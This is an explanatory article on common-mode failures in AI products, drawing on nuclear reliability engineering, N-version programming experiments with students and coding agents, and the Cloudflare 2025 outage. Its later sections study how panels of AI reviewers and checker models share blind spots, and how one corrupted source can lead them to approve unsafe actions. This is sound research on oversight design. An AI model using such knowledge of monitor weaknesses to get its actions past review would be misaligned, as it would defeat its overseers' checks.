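# Common-mode failures in AI systems that start in data pipelines, integration layers and deployment configuration

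## What a common-mode failure is, and where AI systems are exposed to it

A common-mode failure occurs when several parts of a system, each meant to cover for the others, fail in the same way because of a shared cause. Engineers developed the idea largely for nuclear power stations, where a reactor may have four pumps for a job that one or two can do, but one bad maintenance procedure can disable all four. Artificial intelligence (AI) products have the same weakness in less visible places. A model can work just as its developers built it and the product can still fail badly because the data reaching the model, the software around it or the settings it runs under are wrong. The checks that should catch the error often depend on the same data, software or settings.

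### An AI product as a chain

Users usually apply the name "the AI" to a chain of components with a model somewhere in the middle. A hypothetical example is an online shop's assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds.

- The **data pipeline** collects the shop's policy documents every night, cuts them into passages and loads them into a searchable index. Another pipeline, months earlier and at a different company, gathered and cleaned the text on which the model trained.
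- The **model** is the trained network that turns an input text into an output text.
- The **integration layer** is ordinary software. It takes the customer's question, looks up matching passages and the customer's order, packs all of it into one input for the model, and passes the answer to the website, or to the payment system if the assistant may issue refunds.
- The **deployment configuration** is the collection of settings under which everything runs: which version of the model serves which customers, which tools the assistant may use, what the system prompt contains (the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation).
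- The **checks** include evaluations, which are sets of test questions that the shop runs before a release, a second model that reviews answers before they go out, dashboards of error rates and response times, and a person who reads a sample of conversations.

Suppose the nightly job stops without an error message, so the index still holds last year's refund policy. The model reproduces the old policy accurately. The reviewing model compares the answer with the same index and approves it. The evaluation passes because the shop wrote its test questions from the same documents, and the dashboards show normal response times. Of the shop's four checks, only the person reading the sample could catch the error, and only if that person happened to know the new policy.

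### What counts as a common-cause failure

Safety engineers have a wider term, common-cause failure, of which common-mode failure is a special case. A definition with a lot of practical detail comes from NUREG/CR-5485, a 1998 guide by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for probabilistic risk assessment, the discipline that estimates how likely a plant is to suffer a serious accident. An event has to meet four criteria:

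1. Two or more components fail or lose part of their function. Defects that would have caused a failure, had anyone called on the component, count too.
2. The failures fall within a period short enough to put the system's task in doubt.
3. They result from a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism.
4. Each failure lies inside the boundary that the analysts have drawn around the component.

The first criterion also covers components that fail while not in use. A backup model whose access key expired in the spring has already failed in this sense, even if nobody has needed it for a year.

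Failures do not have to be simultaneous to count as a common-mode failure. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), which sets out how the agency applies the concept when it judges plant operators' lapses, rejects that requirement as too strict. If poor maintenance brings down two generators hours apart, the failures still count together if both fall within the time for which the plant needs the generators, for instance 24 hours. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a slightly different test for digital control systems. Its *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009) treats failures as concurrent if the gap between them is too short for repair or recovery.

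The time window for treating faults as simultaneous needs to be longer when nobody can see the damage between inspections. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database in which nine countries pool their records of common-cause failures. For impairments, the project looks across two inspection periods. That rule probably carries over best to AI, where quality often declines without causing an error message or a failed health check (silent degradation). If the shop compares its answers with the current policy once a month, two faults that arise three weeks apart are effectively simultaneous.

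The third criterion involves both a cause, which explains why a part fails, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same cause reaches several parts. The NRC lists hardware quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment as places to look for coupling factors. Two valves may fail together, for example, because one factory made both or because one crew services both from the same instructions. In an AI product, the equivalent may be a shared training set, base model, data file, software library, setting, cloud supplier or team. If a corrupt file is the cause, the coupling factor could be a rule that every server loads the newest copy within a minute, which does no harm until the file is bad. Removing either the cause or the coupling factor prevents the joint failure. The coupling factor is often easier to find in advance, because it is present during normal operation and engineers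 have methods for looking for it.

The NRC and the plants it regulates disagree about how broadly to describe the cause of a failure. The agency's example is a pair of motor-operated valves, where valve A fails because someone set its limit switch wrongly. The agency does not accept a correct limit switch in valve B as proof that the failure was a one-off. If poor control of procedures caused the wrong setting, it could also have led to badly installed packing or the wrong torque in valve B, and a correct limit switch is no evidence against either. The agency also gives no credit for a successful test of the surviving part, because passing once does not reduce its chance of failing to zero.

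If a cause is described as broadly as "poor management", any two failures in one organisation share it, and the concept no longer separates common-mode failures from others. The NRC concedes that the available methods can overestimate the risk as well as underestimate it. Its sensible rule of thumb is to describe the cause at the level where a correction would stop the problem from coming back. If a page is missing from an emergency manual, putting the page back is too narrow a correction, and reviewing how the plant controls its procedures is about right.

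The fourth criterion is the difficult one to apply to AI. Nuclear analysts separately model whatever lies outside a component's boundary. If two pumps stop because their common power supply has failed, the analyst enters the supply as its own item in the model of the plant. The term "common-cause failure" then covers only the dependencies that nobody has modelled individually. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) advises modelling specific dependencies explicitly whenever possible. By that standard, the shop's stale index is a failed support system, and the incident is not a common-cause failure.

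But the strict reading requires a map of the system showing that both the assistant and its reviewer rely on the index, and an AI product may have no such map. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a looser definition that suits AI better: failures of several items, which would otherwise be considered independent of one another, from a single cause. The important part is "otherwise be considered independent", which fits the shop's belief that it had a second opinion.

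### Common-mode and common-cause

"Common-mode failure" and "common-cause failure" have never had settled meanings. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used "common-mode failure" for dependent failures of every kind. Later studies split these into types and adopted "common-cause" for failures of redundant parts with a shared cause. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, requires both a single event or cause and failure in the same manner. The International Organization for Standardization's definition, which the IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures* reproduces for the drilling industry, requires failure in the same way but allows different causes. The IAEA's 2009 report avoids "common-mode" on the ground that "common-cause" covers more of the effects. A technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, *On the definition of common-cause failures*,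 stated that even "common-cause failure" had no standard definition and meant different things to different people.

Electropedia's sense is worth keeping because it identifies the situation in which redundancy gives no protection. Suppose a bad software update reaches both the shop's assistant and the reviewing model. If the assistant starts to misstate refund terms and the reviewer crashes, the two failures have a common cause but not a common mode. The crash is visible, and a carefully built integration layer holds back any answer that has not been reviewed. If the assistant misstates the terms and the reviewer wrongly passes them, the failure is common-mode. Both parts are wrong in the same direction, so neither can compensate for the other and the error reaches the customer.

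"The same way" refers to what a part does as seen from outside. Two valves that both fail to open share a failure mode even if one has a wrong switch setting and the other has bad packing. In practice, at least for machinery, the two concepts overlap heavily. The NRC's review of events at US plants found that a shared cause usually made redundant parts fail in the same mode.

### What a shared cause costs: the beta-factor model

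The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify shared causes of failure. Let Q be the probability that a unit fails when needed, and β (beta) the fraction of those failures due to causes that make all the units fail together. A unit's failure probability then splits into an independent part, (1−β)Q, and a shared part, βQ.

Two redundant units can both fail along two routes. Each may suffer a private failure, with probability (1−β)Q times (1−β)Q. Or the shared cause may strike, with probability βQ, and take both. Adding the routes, and ignoring the tiny chance that both happen, gives

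$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx ((1-\beta)Q)^2 + \beta Q$$

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the private route contributes 0.009 squared, or 0.000081, and the shared route contributes 0.001, so the pair's probability of failure is about 0.00108. If the units were independent, it would be 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. A shared fraction of one tenth therefore makes the pair almost eleven times as likely to fail, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine tenths of the risk.

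The error from assuming independence grows with more units. Adding a third unit cuts the private term to 0.009 cubed, which is less than one in a million, but leaves the shared term unchanged, so the total drops only from 0.00108 to about 0.00100. An engineer who assumed independence would expect one in a million, which is too low by a factor of a thousand. Halving β instead lowers the two-unit figure to about 0.0006. For units that fail one time in a hundred, the shared route accounts for most joint failures once β passes roughly 1%, so an engineer who wants to rely on the squared figure has to show that the units share almost nothing.

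The value 0.1 is more a convention than a measurement. In its 1992 procedures, the IAEA suggests it as a presumably conservative figure for a first screening, to decide which groups of parts need proper study. The model is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit. Of the 2,197 events that Chatri and colleagues count in the international database, 173 disabled every redundant part in the group, and 267 disabled at least two but not all. The rest were milder, with parts degraded or beginning to fail. For groups of three or more, analysts therefore tend to use models with a separate probability for each number of failed parts, such as the alpha-factor model that the NRC uses. The choice of model may matter less than it seems, since two benchmark exercises in the 1980s, one European and one Scandinavian, found that it made little difference if the underlying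 data were consistent.

For any one group of parts, these events are rare, at about 0.010 a year, or once a century. Chatri and colleagues also report that the dominant causes of the complete failures were human actions in designing or operating the parts, not manufacturing defects. Digital control systems account for only ten events, but those occurred in just 59 years of observation summed over all the groups, a rate of about 0.17 a year, or some sixteen times the overall rate. Five of the ten disabled every redundant part. Ten events are far too few for a reliable rate, and the project began collecting digital cases only recently, so the ratio may well shrink, although one would expect software to have a higher rate.

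Pumps corrode and wear at different rates, and slowly enough that operators have a chance to repair one before the next fails. Software does not wear out, but its faults are present in every copy from the day of installation, and a copy fails whenever the right condition occurs. According to the IAEA, a common-cause failure of this kind requires the same fault in several components and a triggering event that exposes it, which may involve time, data or hardware. When both are present, the failure always follows. If ten copies of a program all receive the same bad file, all ten fail in the same way, so β is effectively 1 for such a fault.

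A large AI service usually runs identical copies of a model on many machines. The copies protect the service when one machine fails, but not when they all receive the same wrong input or setting. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so two copies may answer the same question differently. But if they are all given last year's refund period, nearly all their answers about refunds will still include it. Having separate teams write separate programs does not solve the problem either, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed by experiment in 1986.

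### Latent faults that have to coincide

A different kind of failure happens when several causes combine, even if they have no shared origin. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, is its best-known theorist. He studied disasters of the 1980s, including the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the fire at King's Cross station in London. Reason (1990) argued in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that such accidents have several causes, each "necessary but singly insufficient". Most of these causes are latent, meaning that someone made a decision about design, management or maintenance long before the accident, and it did no harm until a local event triggered it.

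The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, is an example. An overworked and understaffed crew left harbour with the bow doors open while management was pressing them to keep a tight schedule for docking at Dover. The ship lay nose-down that day because the tide was unusually high and the docking facilities did not suit her. The tide was at least part of the trigger, but the understaffing and the tight schedule had been present on many uneventful crossings.

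*Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, the image by which most people know the idea. Each slice has holes, and harm gets through only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. In Reason's account the holes keep opening, closing and moving, although people often draw them as fixed. The quantity to measure is therefore how much of the time each hole is open.

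Reason wrote mainly about human decisions, but a latent fault in an AI product can be any defect that has not yet done visible harm, such as a wrong default setting or a reviewing model that someone switched off for a test and forgot to turn back on. Backups help such faults last, because a fault that a backup covers produces no symptoms and nobody looks for it. This must be part of why, as Reason observed, elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it.

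Suppose the shop now has two latent faults. Its index is out of date 10% of the time. The reviewing model now has its own copy of the current policy, but it is switched off 5% of the time because some releases reset a setting. The trigger is a customer question about a recently changed rule, which comes once a week on average. If the two faults occur independently, both are present in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of weeks. The shop then gives a wrong answer about once in 200 weeks, or slightly more often than once in four years, so it would look reliable to anyone observing it in an average year.

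Each percentage depends on how often a fault arises and how long it lasts. Suppose the index goes stale once every 50 weeks and someone notices after 5 weeks, which makes 10%, while the reviewer goes off once every 40 weeks and stays off for 2, which makes 5%. If the staff become slower and both faults last twice as long, the shares become 20% and 10%, their product is 0.02, and the wrong answer comes once in 50 weeks. Failure is then four times as frequent, although nobody makes more mistakes. With three latent faults, the same delay would make failures eight times as frequent. If the staff instead find both faults in half the original time, the shop can expect one failure in 800 weeks.

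These figures assume that the two faults are independent, which is optimistic. Suppose that one careless kind of release causes both, so that the reviewer is off only in weeks when the index is also stale. Both faults are then present 5% of the time instead of 0.5%, so the failure occurs once in 20 weeks, ten times as often as it would if the faults were independent.

### Two patterns under one name

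People use "common-mode failure" loosely for two different things. One is a shared cause, where a single event damages several parts that should have been independent. The other is a coincidence of latent faults, where several separate faults combine into a failure that would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. A stale index and a switched-off reviewer are not strictly a common-mode failure, because they break in different ways and for different reasons.

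The right fix depends on whether the checks failed from a shared cause or by coincidence. If they all read the same stale index, another reviewer that reads it adds nothing. If they failed by coincidence, another separate check helps a lot. One that is out of action 10% of the time would extend the shop's 200 weeks to 2,000. Someone who mistakes a shared cause for bad luck will add more copies of the component that failed.

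Many real incidents contain both patterns, and the IAEA's account of software shows how. A fault that lies dormant in every copy of a program is latent, and it is also shared. The trigger that exposes it produces a common-cause failure on the spot. So it is more useful to put two questions to an incident than to file it under one heading:

- What did the failed parts share?
- Which faults had to be present together?

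The question about sharing is best answered by naming the cause and the coupling factor separately, at the level where a correction would stop a recurrence. To answer the question about coincidence, an analyst can ask whether the failure would still have happened without a given fault. If it would, that fault was a defect but not part of this failure.

Hindsight makes the test too easy to pass. Reason admitted that the theory was far from workable and its terms too vague, and said that it would be in trouble if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. The evidence in the 1990 paper only partly addresses this concern. An industry body had traced 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 to 387 root causes, and only about 8% of these causes began with the operators at the controls. Most of the others lay in maintenance, design and management, but the figures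 do not show that they had been dormant for long, or that anyone could have picked them out beforehand from the many defects that never hurt anybody.

Every system has some latent faults, as Reason also said. An investigator who examines a failed AI product will find several, and would probably have found several the week before, when it was working. So a list of latent faults in a company's account of an incident is, by itself, weak evidence that they caused it. The evidence is stronger when engineers can reproduce the failure with the faults in place and stop it by fixing one of them.

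## What redundancy buys when AI programs or reviewers share an input

Redundant parts that share a cause of failure add less protection against failure than their number suggests, but they usually still add some. Engineers have been trying to measure this shortfall in software since the 1980s, and in 2026 researchers repeated the best-known experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. The results matter both for generating several versions of a program with AI and letting them vote, and for asking several AI reviewers to approve an action.

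### The 1986 experiment

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and a voter takes the majority's output as correct. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes, so that the versions fail independently. By the mid-1980s, a pair of separately written programs controlled the Airbus A310's slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used another pair to control signals, which turned red if the two programs disagreed.

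Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. Each program took up to 100 radar points, evaluated fifteen conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any book but not each other, and a program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and counted a failure whenever any of 241 output values differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

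Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

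Attending the same university does not explain the shared faults, because every one found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, also shared several faults with others. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them may be zero but forgot that it may be 180 degrees. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of those cases too. Programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that had it, but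 it made more than one program fail on only eight cases.

The experiment refuted the assumption of independent failure for this problem. Knight and Leveson said explicitly that it did not show that N-version programming fails to work. They wrote that reliability may be lower than the theory predicts, and that using more versions might make up for that. They advised against relying on the method where lives are at stake until more evidence came in. Some advocates of the method attacked the paper, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misstated what they had done.

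### Why separate authors still fail together

An explanation was available before the experiment appeared in print. In a NASA memorandum, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the observation that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers, out of everyone who might have done the job, whose program would fail on input x. If someone picks two programmers at random and they work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²], and by the definition of variance

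$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is what independence would give. The second is the penalty for uneven difficulty, and it vanishes only if practically every input is equally hard. The programmers need not communicate, or share a teacher or a textbook, for their programs to fail together more often than chance predicts. (The beta-factor model puts the shared part into a single fraction, whereas θ lets it vary from input to input.)

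Suppose that half of all programs fail (θ = 0.5) on 1% of inputs and that none fail on the rest. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If programs failed independently, two would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is 100 times as high.

Whether a vote helps depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. Throughout the table, a single program's overall probability of failure is 0.005, and only the spread of difficulty across inputs changes. Programs fail only on inputs in the hard share.

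| Share of inputs that are hard | θ on the hard inputs | Two programs both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.000075 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.0007 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.625% | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.0056 |

When 10% of inputs are hard, two programs fail together ten times as often as independence predicts, yet a majority vote among three still cuts the failure rate to about a seventh of a single program's. The correlation removes part of the gain from voting, but the programs still make enough separate mistakes for a vote to help. If θ, the chance that a program fails on a hard input, is 0.5, voting has no benefit because a majority of three is as likely to be wrong as one program. Above 0.5, the majority is usually wrong on hard inputs, so voting increases failures, and adding voters increases them further.

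Hardly any data existed, so Eckhardt and Lee also worked through an invented distribution that they considered plausible, in which θ never exceeds 0.1 and a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. Using five versions reduced failures by a factor of roughly 100, but the factor would have been more than 100,000 if the versions had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion runs took seventeen versions, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures.

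The same reasoning applies when one AI writes code and another checks it, although the two then have separate difficulty functions. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes b(x) for the probability that the builder introduces a certain kind of flaw in task x, and t(x) for the probability that the checker misses it. Flaws then escape both with probability

$$P_{\text{esc}} = E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

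If both fail half the time on the same 1% of tasks and never elsewhere, the result is again 0.0025. If the checker's bad 1% consists of different tasks, the covariance is negative and no flaw escapes. So a mediocre checker with different blind spots can be more useful than a good one that shares the builder's. In principle, one can measure the covariance by comparing how often the checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted from another source. As Ghanem says, nobody has yet measured it across building, defending and testing together, so the claim that AI systems in these three roles fail together is still a hypothesis.

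### The experiment repeated with coding agents

A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it write, run and correct programs by itself. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave such agents the same materials the students had received: the 1986 specification, word for word, fifteen worked examples and a function for comparing real numbers. They used 23 models in five agent products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations with one attempt each.

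Forty-eight of the programs passed a 200-case screen like the original one. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced ones that gave wrong answers. When the 48 then ran on a million random cases, 27 never failed, most of the others failed on a few hundred, and one failed on 10,469.

In 429 cases, two or more programs failed, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent. That ratio of 3.7 probably understates the dependence, because about three-quarters of the expected figure comes from the one bad program, whose many failures would overlap with others by chance. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, there were 419 such cases, compared with 4.91 expected. Using different languages and agents did little to spread the failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both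 programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the joint failures come from one mistake in geometry. Conditions 9 and 14 of the specification test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that encloses them. The Rust programs failed on no other conditions, so these two conditions account for all 419 of their joint failures and at least 419 of the 429 in the whole set.

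Ron and colleagues' analysis of the faults supports a narrower claim than their statement that most of the errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification. They found real ambiguity in only two conditions, 3 and 10, which concern angles. A programmer can compare either the interior angle or its complement with a threshold. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with the limited-precision comparison function it changes the answer in borderline cases. This ambiguity can be solely responsible for at most ten of the joint failures, because 419 of them would have happened anyway. The passages about circles are hard rather than unclear. Knight and Leveson had likewise concluded that none of the common faults in their experiment came from an ambiguous or deficient specification.

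The distinction affects the remedy. A clearer text would have prevented few of the joint failures, but a handful of tests with points in a nearly straight line would probably have exposed the circle mistake. Random screening was unlikely to find it, because a fault that appears in 419 of every million cases has only about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random ones.

#### What the vote gained

Ron and colleagues then formed every group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 in all, and counted how often at least two members of a group failed together. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. Of the groups, 11,844 (68%) had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed on 419 cases, while the worst single program failed on 10,469.

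The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing the same 419 failures. In that case, a group fails on those inputs if it contains two or three of the 18. That is true of 5,406 groups, or 31%, and 31% of 419 is about 131, almost exactly the observed mean. Under the same assumption, a randomly chosen program has the shared fault with probability 18/48, or 37.5%, so voting lowered the risk from that fault only to 31%. More than four-fifths of the fall in the mean came from outvoting the one bad program, whose other 10,000 or so failures almost never coincided with another program's. This matches Eckhardt and Lee's account, since θ was about 0.375 on the 419 inputs, close enough to a half that voting helped little, and very low on nearly all the others.

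So the vote mainly protected against picking a bad program by chance. This is useful if nobody can tell in advance which program is bad, although 27 of the programs had no failures for a vote to remove. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is a useful engineering strategy. That may be right, but the evidence comes from one problem, with one program per configuration, and the size of the gain depends heavily on a single outlier. The agents' programs also failed less often than the students', which had a mean failure rate of about 700 in a million. According to Shape of Code, later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates, so the difference may be due more to the students than to AI.

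A broader test, reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), gave a less favourable result. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. After programs that failed three basic tests were discarded, a single program passed every remaining test 88% of the time. A vote among five programs raised this to 91%, an improvement 44% as large as would have been possible if the programs failed independently. For five programs from the same model, the corresponding figure was 24%. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and varying the prompt hardly helped.

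In that experiment no combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached 97%, while GPT-OSS, one of the two, reached 98% alone. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that programs failing on different tests often had the same underlying fault, so some of the apparent variety was not real. They did not test the largest models of the time. The problems were self-contained puzzles with precise specifications, which they regard as a best case for independence because production software has vaguer requirements and more dependencies.

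### Several reviewers reading the same thing

Several AI models can also review a piece of work, or vote on whether an action should go ahead. Measurements of such panels show a similar loss. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The analysis converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

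$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With k = 9 judges and ρ = 0.391, the formula gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would be equivalent to three independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

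Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges (models anyone can download) provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. In Kohli's experiment, items that divided the human annotators explained only a small part of this overlap. Models seem to find different things hard than people do, and to share those difficulties with one another. People also often disagree on these questions, so the exact figures may not apply to reviewers who check plain facts.

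In all of these experiments, the programs and judges received correct inputs. In practice, reviewers may all read the same outdated source, as the shop's two models did with the old refund policy.

### How many faults it takes to carry a vote

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose a way to count this exposure. They have in mind AI agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems, such as deleting a copy of a database or loosening a security rule. The count takes three steps:

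1. List the faults that could arise upstream of the reviewers, such as a stale feed, a corrupted document or a broken tool. Add one private error for each reviewer.
2. For each fault, note which reviewers it can reach.
3. Find the smallest set of faults that together reach enough reviewers to pass the vote.

The size of that set is called the "structural epistemic cut", written κ_E. If the cut is one, a single fault could be enough to decide the vote.

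Suppose deleting a database copy requires approval from three of five reviewers. Reviewers A, B and C read the same telemetry (the measurements a system reports about itself), D reads network logs, and E reads the database's transaction records. If the telemetry is stale and shows no activity on a copy that customers are using, A, B and C may all approve its deletion, so one fault can be enough for a wrongful approval. If C has a separate source, at least two faults are needed, because the stale telemetry misleads only A and B. With five separate sources, at least three faults are needed, which is the highest minimum possible when three approvals suffice.

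Adding members to a weak panel does not strengthen it if the number of approvals required stays the same. Suppose F and G join, each with an excellent source of their own, and three approvals still suffice. A, B and C can still carry the vote by themselves, and the same stale telemetry still reaches all three. He and Yu prove the general rule that any group that could carry the vote before the new members joined can still carry it afterwards, so any set of faults that could mislead such a group still can. New members can even weaken the panel. If the telemetry reaches only A and B, and a sixth reviewer who also reads it joins, the cut drops from two to one.

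Separating the sources or requiring more approvals does help. If the panel of seven needs four approvals, the three members that rely on the telemetry can no longer approve an action on their own, so it takes at least two faults to approve an unsound one. But a higher threshold also means that fewer mistaken rejections can block a sound action.

If every wrong approval traces back to a listed fault and the map includes every path from a fault to a reviewer, the cut also guarantees that an unsafe action cannot pass unless at least κ_E of the listed faults occur. These conditions are hard to meet. Two reviewers may query different services that both read one database, so a fault there reaches both reviewers. Discovering a hidden connection can lower the cut but never raise it, so an incomplete map can overstate the panel's protection. Nuclear analysts face much the same difficulty when deciding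 which shared supplies to model. The difficulty also applies to the AI models themselves, since five copies of one model with five separate sources have a cut of three only if the list ignores faults in the model.

The cut counts the faults that could carry a vote. It doesn't reflect how likely those faults are, or whether a reviewer would notice an old timestamp and refuse, so two panels with a cut of one may differ greatly in risk.

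The evidence for the measure comes from proofs and simulation, not field data. In the simulation, He and Yu corrupted one source and counted how often at least two of three reviewers approved an unsafe action. This happened 97.3% of the time when three copies of one model read the corrupted source, and 96.8% when three different models read it. When the reviewers had separate sources, the rate was 6.7%, whether or not the models differed. The reviewers also disagreed in 91% of cases instead of 26%, which would give an operator a sign that something upstream was wrong.

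But these percentages follow from the simulation's settings. If each simulated reviewer who reads a bad source approves with probability 0.94, at least two of three approve 99% of the time. The "different models" differed only in their labels, so the simulation cannot show how much real variety would help. He and Yu also prepared 120 test tasks for real models, but the paper has no results for them. In 80 of the tasks, the proposed action is unsafe, and one of the three sources is corrupted while the other two are truthful.

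In November 2026, a follow-up paper, *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026), extended the tests to live language models and a physical database cluster. Its new system counts independent sources of measurement instead of agreeing agents, and it let no unsafe action through as long as its assumptions held. He and Yu still built and labelled the test settings themselves. In an early pilot of 40 cases, strict checking stopped every unsafe action but also blocked the repair in all 19 incidents that needed one.

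## Cloudflare, November 2025: a bot detector's data file stops a large part of the web

In He and Yu's simulation, one corrupted source misled every reviewer that read it. The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 was similar, but the source was a data file and its readers were machines across Cloudflare's worldwide network. Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, keeping copies of pages, filtering out attacks and passing on the remaining requests. They handle roughly a fifth of web traffic, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). For about three hours, many of the sites behind them returned error pages. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected services.

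Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained the fault within hours of the repair in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, called the report unusually detailed. It is the company's own account, but ThousandEyes' external measurements match it on the timing and pattern of failures.

### The model and its feature file

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it. According to Cloudflare's documentation, a score of 1 means the request is almost certainly automated, and 99 means it almost certainly came from a person. Customers write their own rules based on the score. A ticket seller, for instance, might block every request that scores below 30, because Cloudflare classes scores from 1 to 29 as automated or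 likely automated.

A feature is a trait of a request that the model uses to make its prediction, and the feature file contains these traits. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes. Cloudflare then sends the new copy to every machine in its network, because bot operators change tactics quickly and a detector with old features would miss their bots.

The model runs inside the core proxy, the program that processes each request once Cloudflare has accepted the visitor's connection. The proxy consists of modules for different products, such as the firewall and Bot Management. If the bot module crashes, the proxy cannot finish any request that depends on that module, even if the website behind the proxy is working.

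### The chain of faults

The database system spreads its data over many machines. Accounts normally read a table through a database named "default", which forwards each query to the underlying tables in another database, "r0". Until that day, an account that requested a list of columns saw only the ones in "default", although it already had implicit access to "r0". At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change that made this access explicit, so that they could apply limits and permissions to each user separately and prevent one user's bad query from slowing down the others. The change worked as intended, but it caused harm because at least one program requested a list of columns without specifying the database.

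The query that builds the feature file requested the names and types of all columns in a table called "http_requests_features", without filtering by database name. This made no difference while only one database was visible to accounts. Once "r0" also became visible, the query returned the same columns again, and each extra row became an extra feature in the file.

No check between the database and the proxies stopped the enlarged file. Cloudflare had generated the file internally and trusted it. A check would have had nothing to reject as long as the query returned sensible results. Martin Greenfield, head of the monitoring company Quod Orbis, said in Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019* that most organisations lack such automated validation.

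The bot module accepts at most 200 features. This limit lets it reserve memory in advance, which makes it faster, and prevents an oversized file from using up a machine's memory. The module was using about 60 features.

It is unclear from the published numbers how the file exceeded the cap of 200 features. Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, and the list had to more than triple to pass 200. Elsewhere he writes that the rows more than doubled, which is compatible with that, but he doesn't explain where so many came from. The rest of the explanation doesn't depend on this, since he is clear that the file on the servers had more than 200 features.

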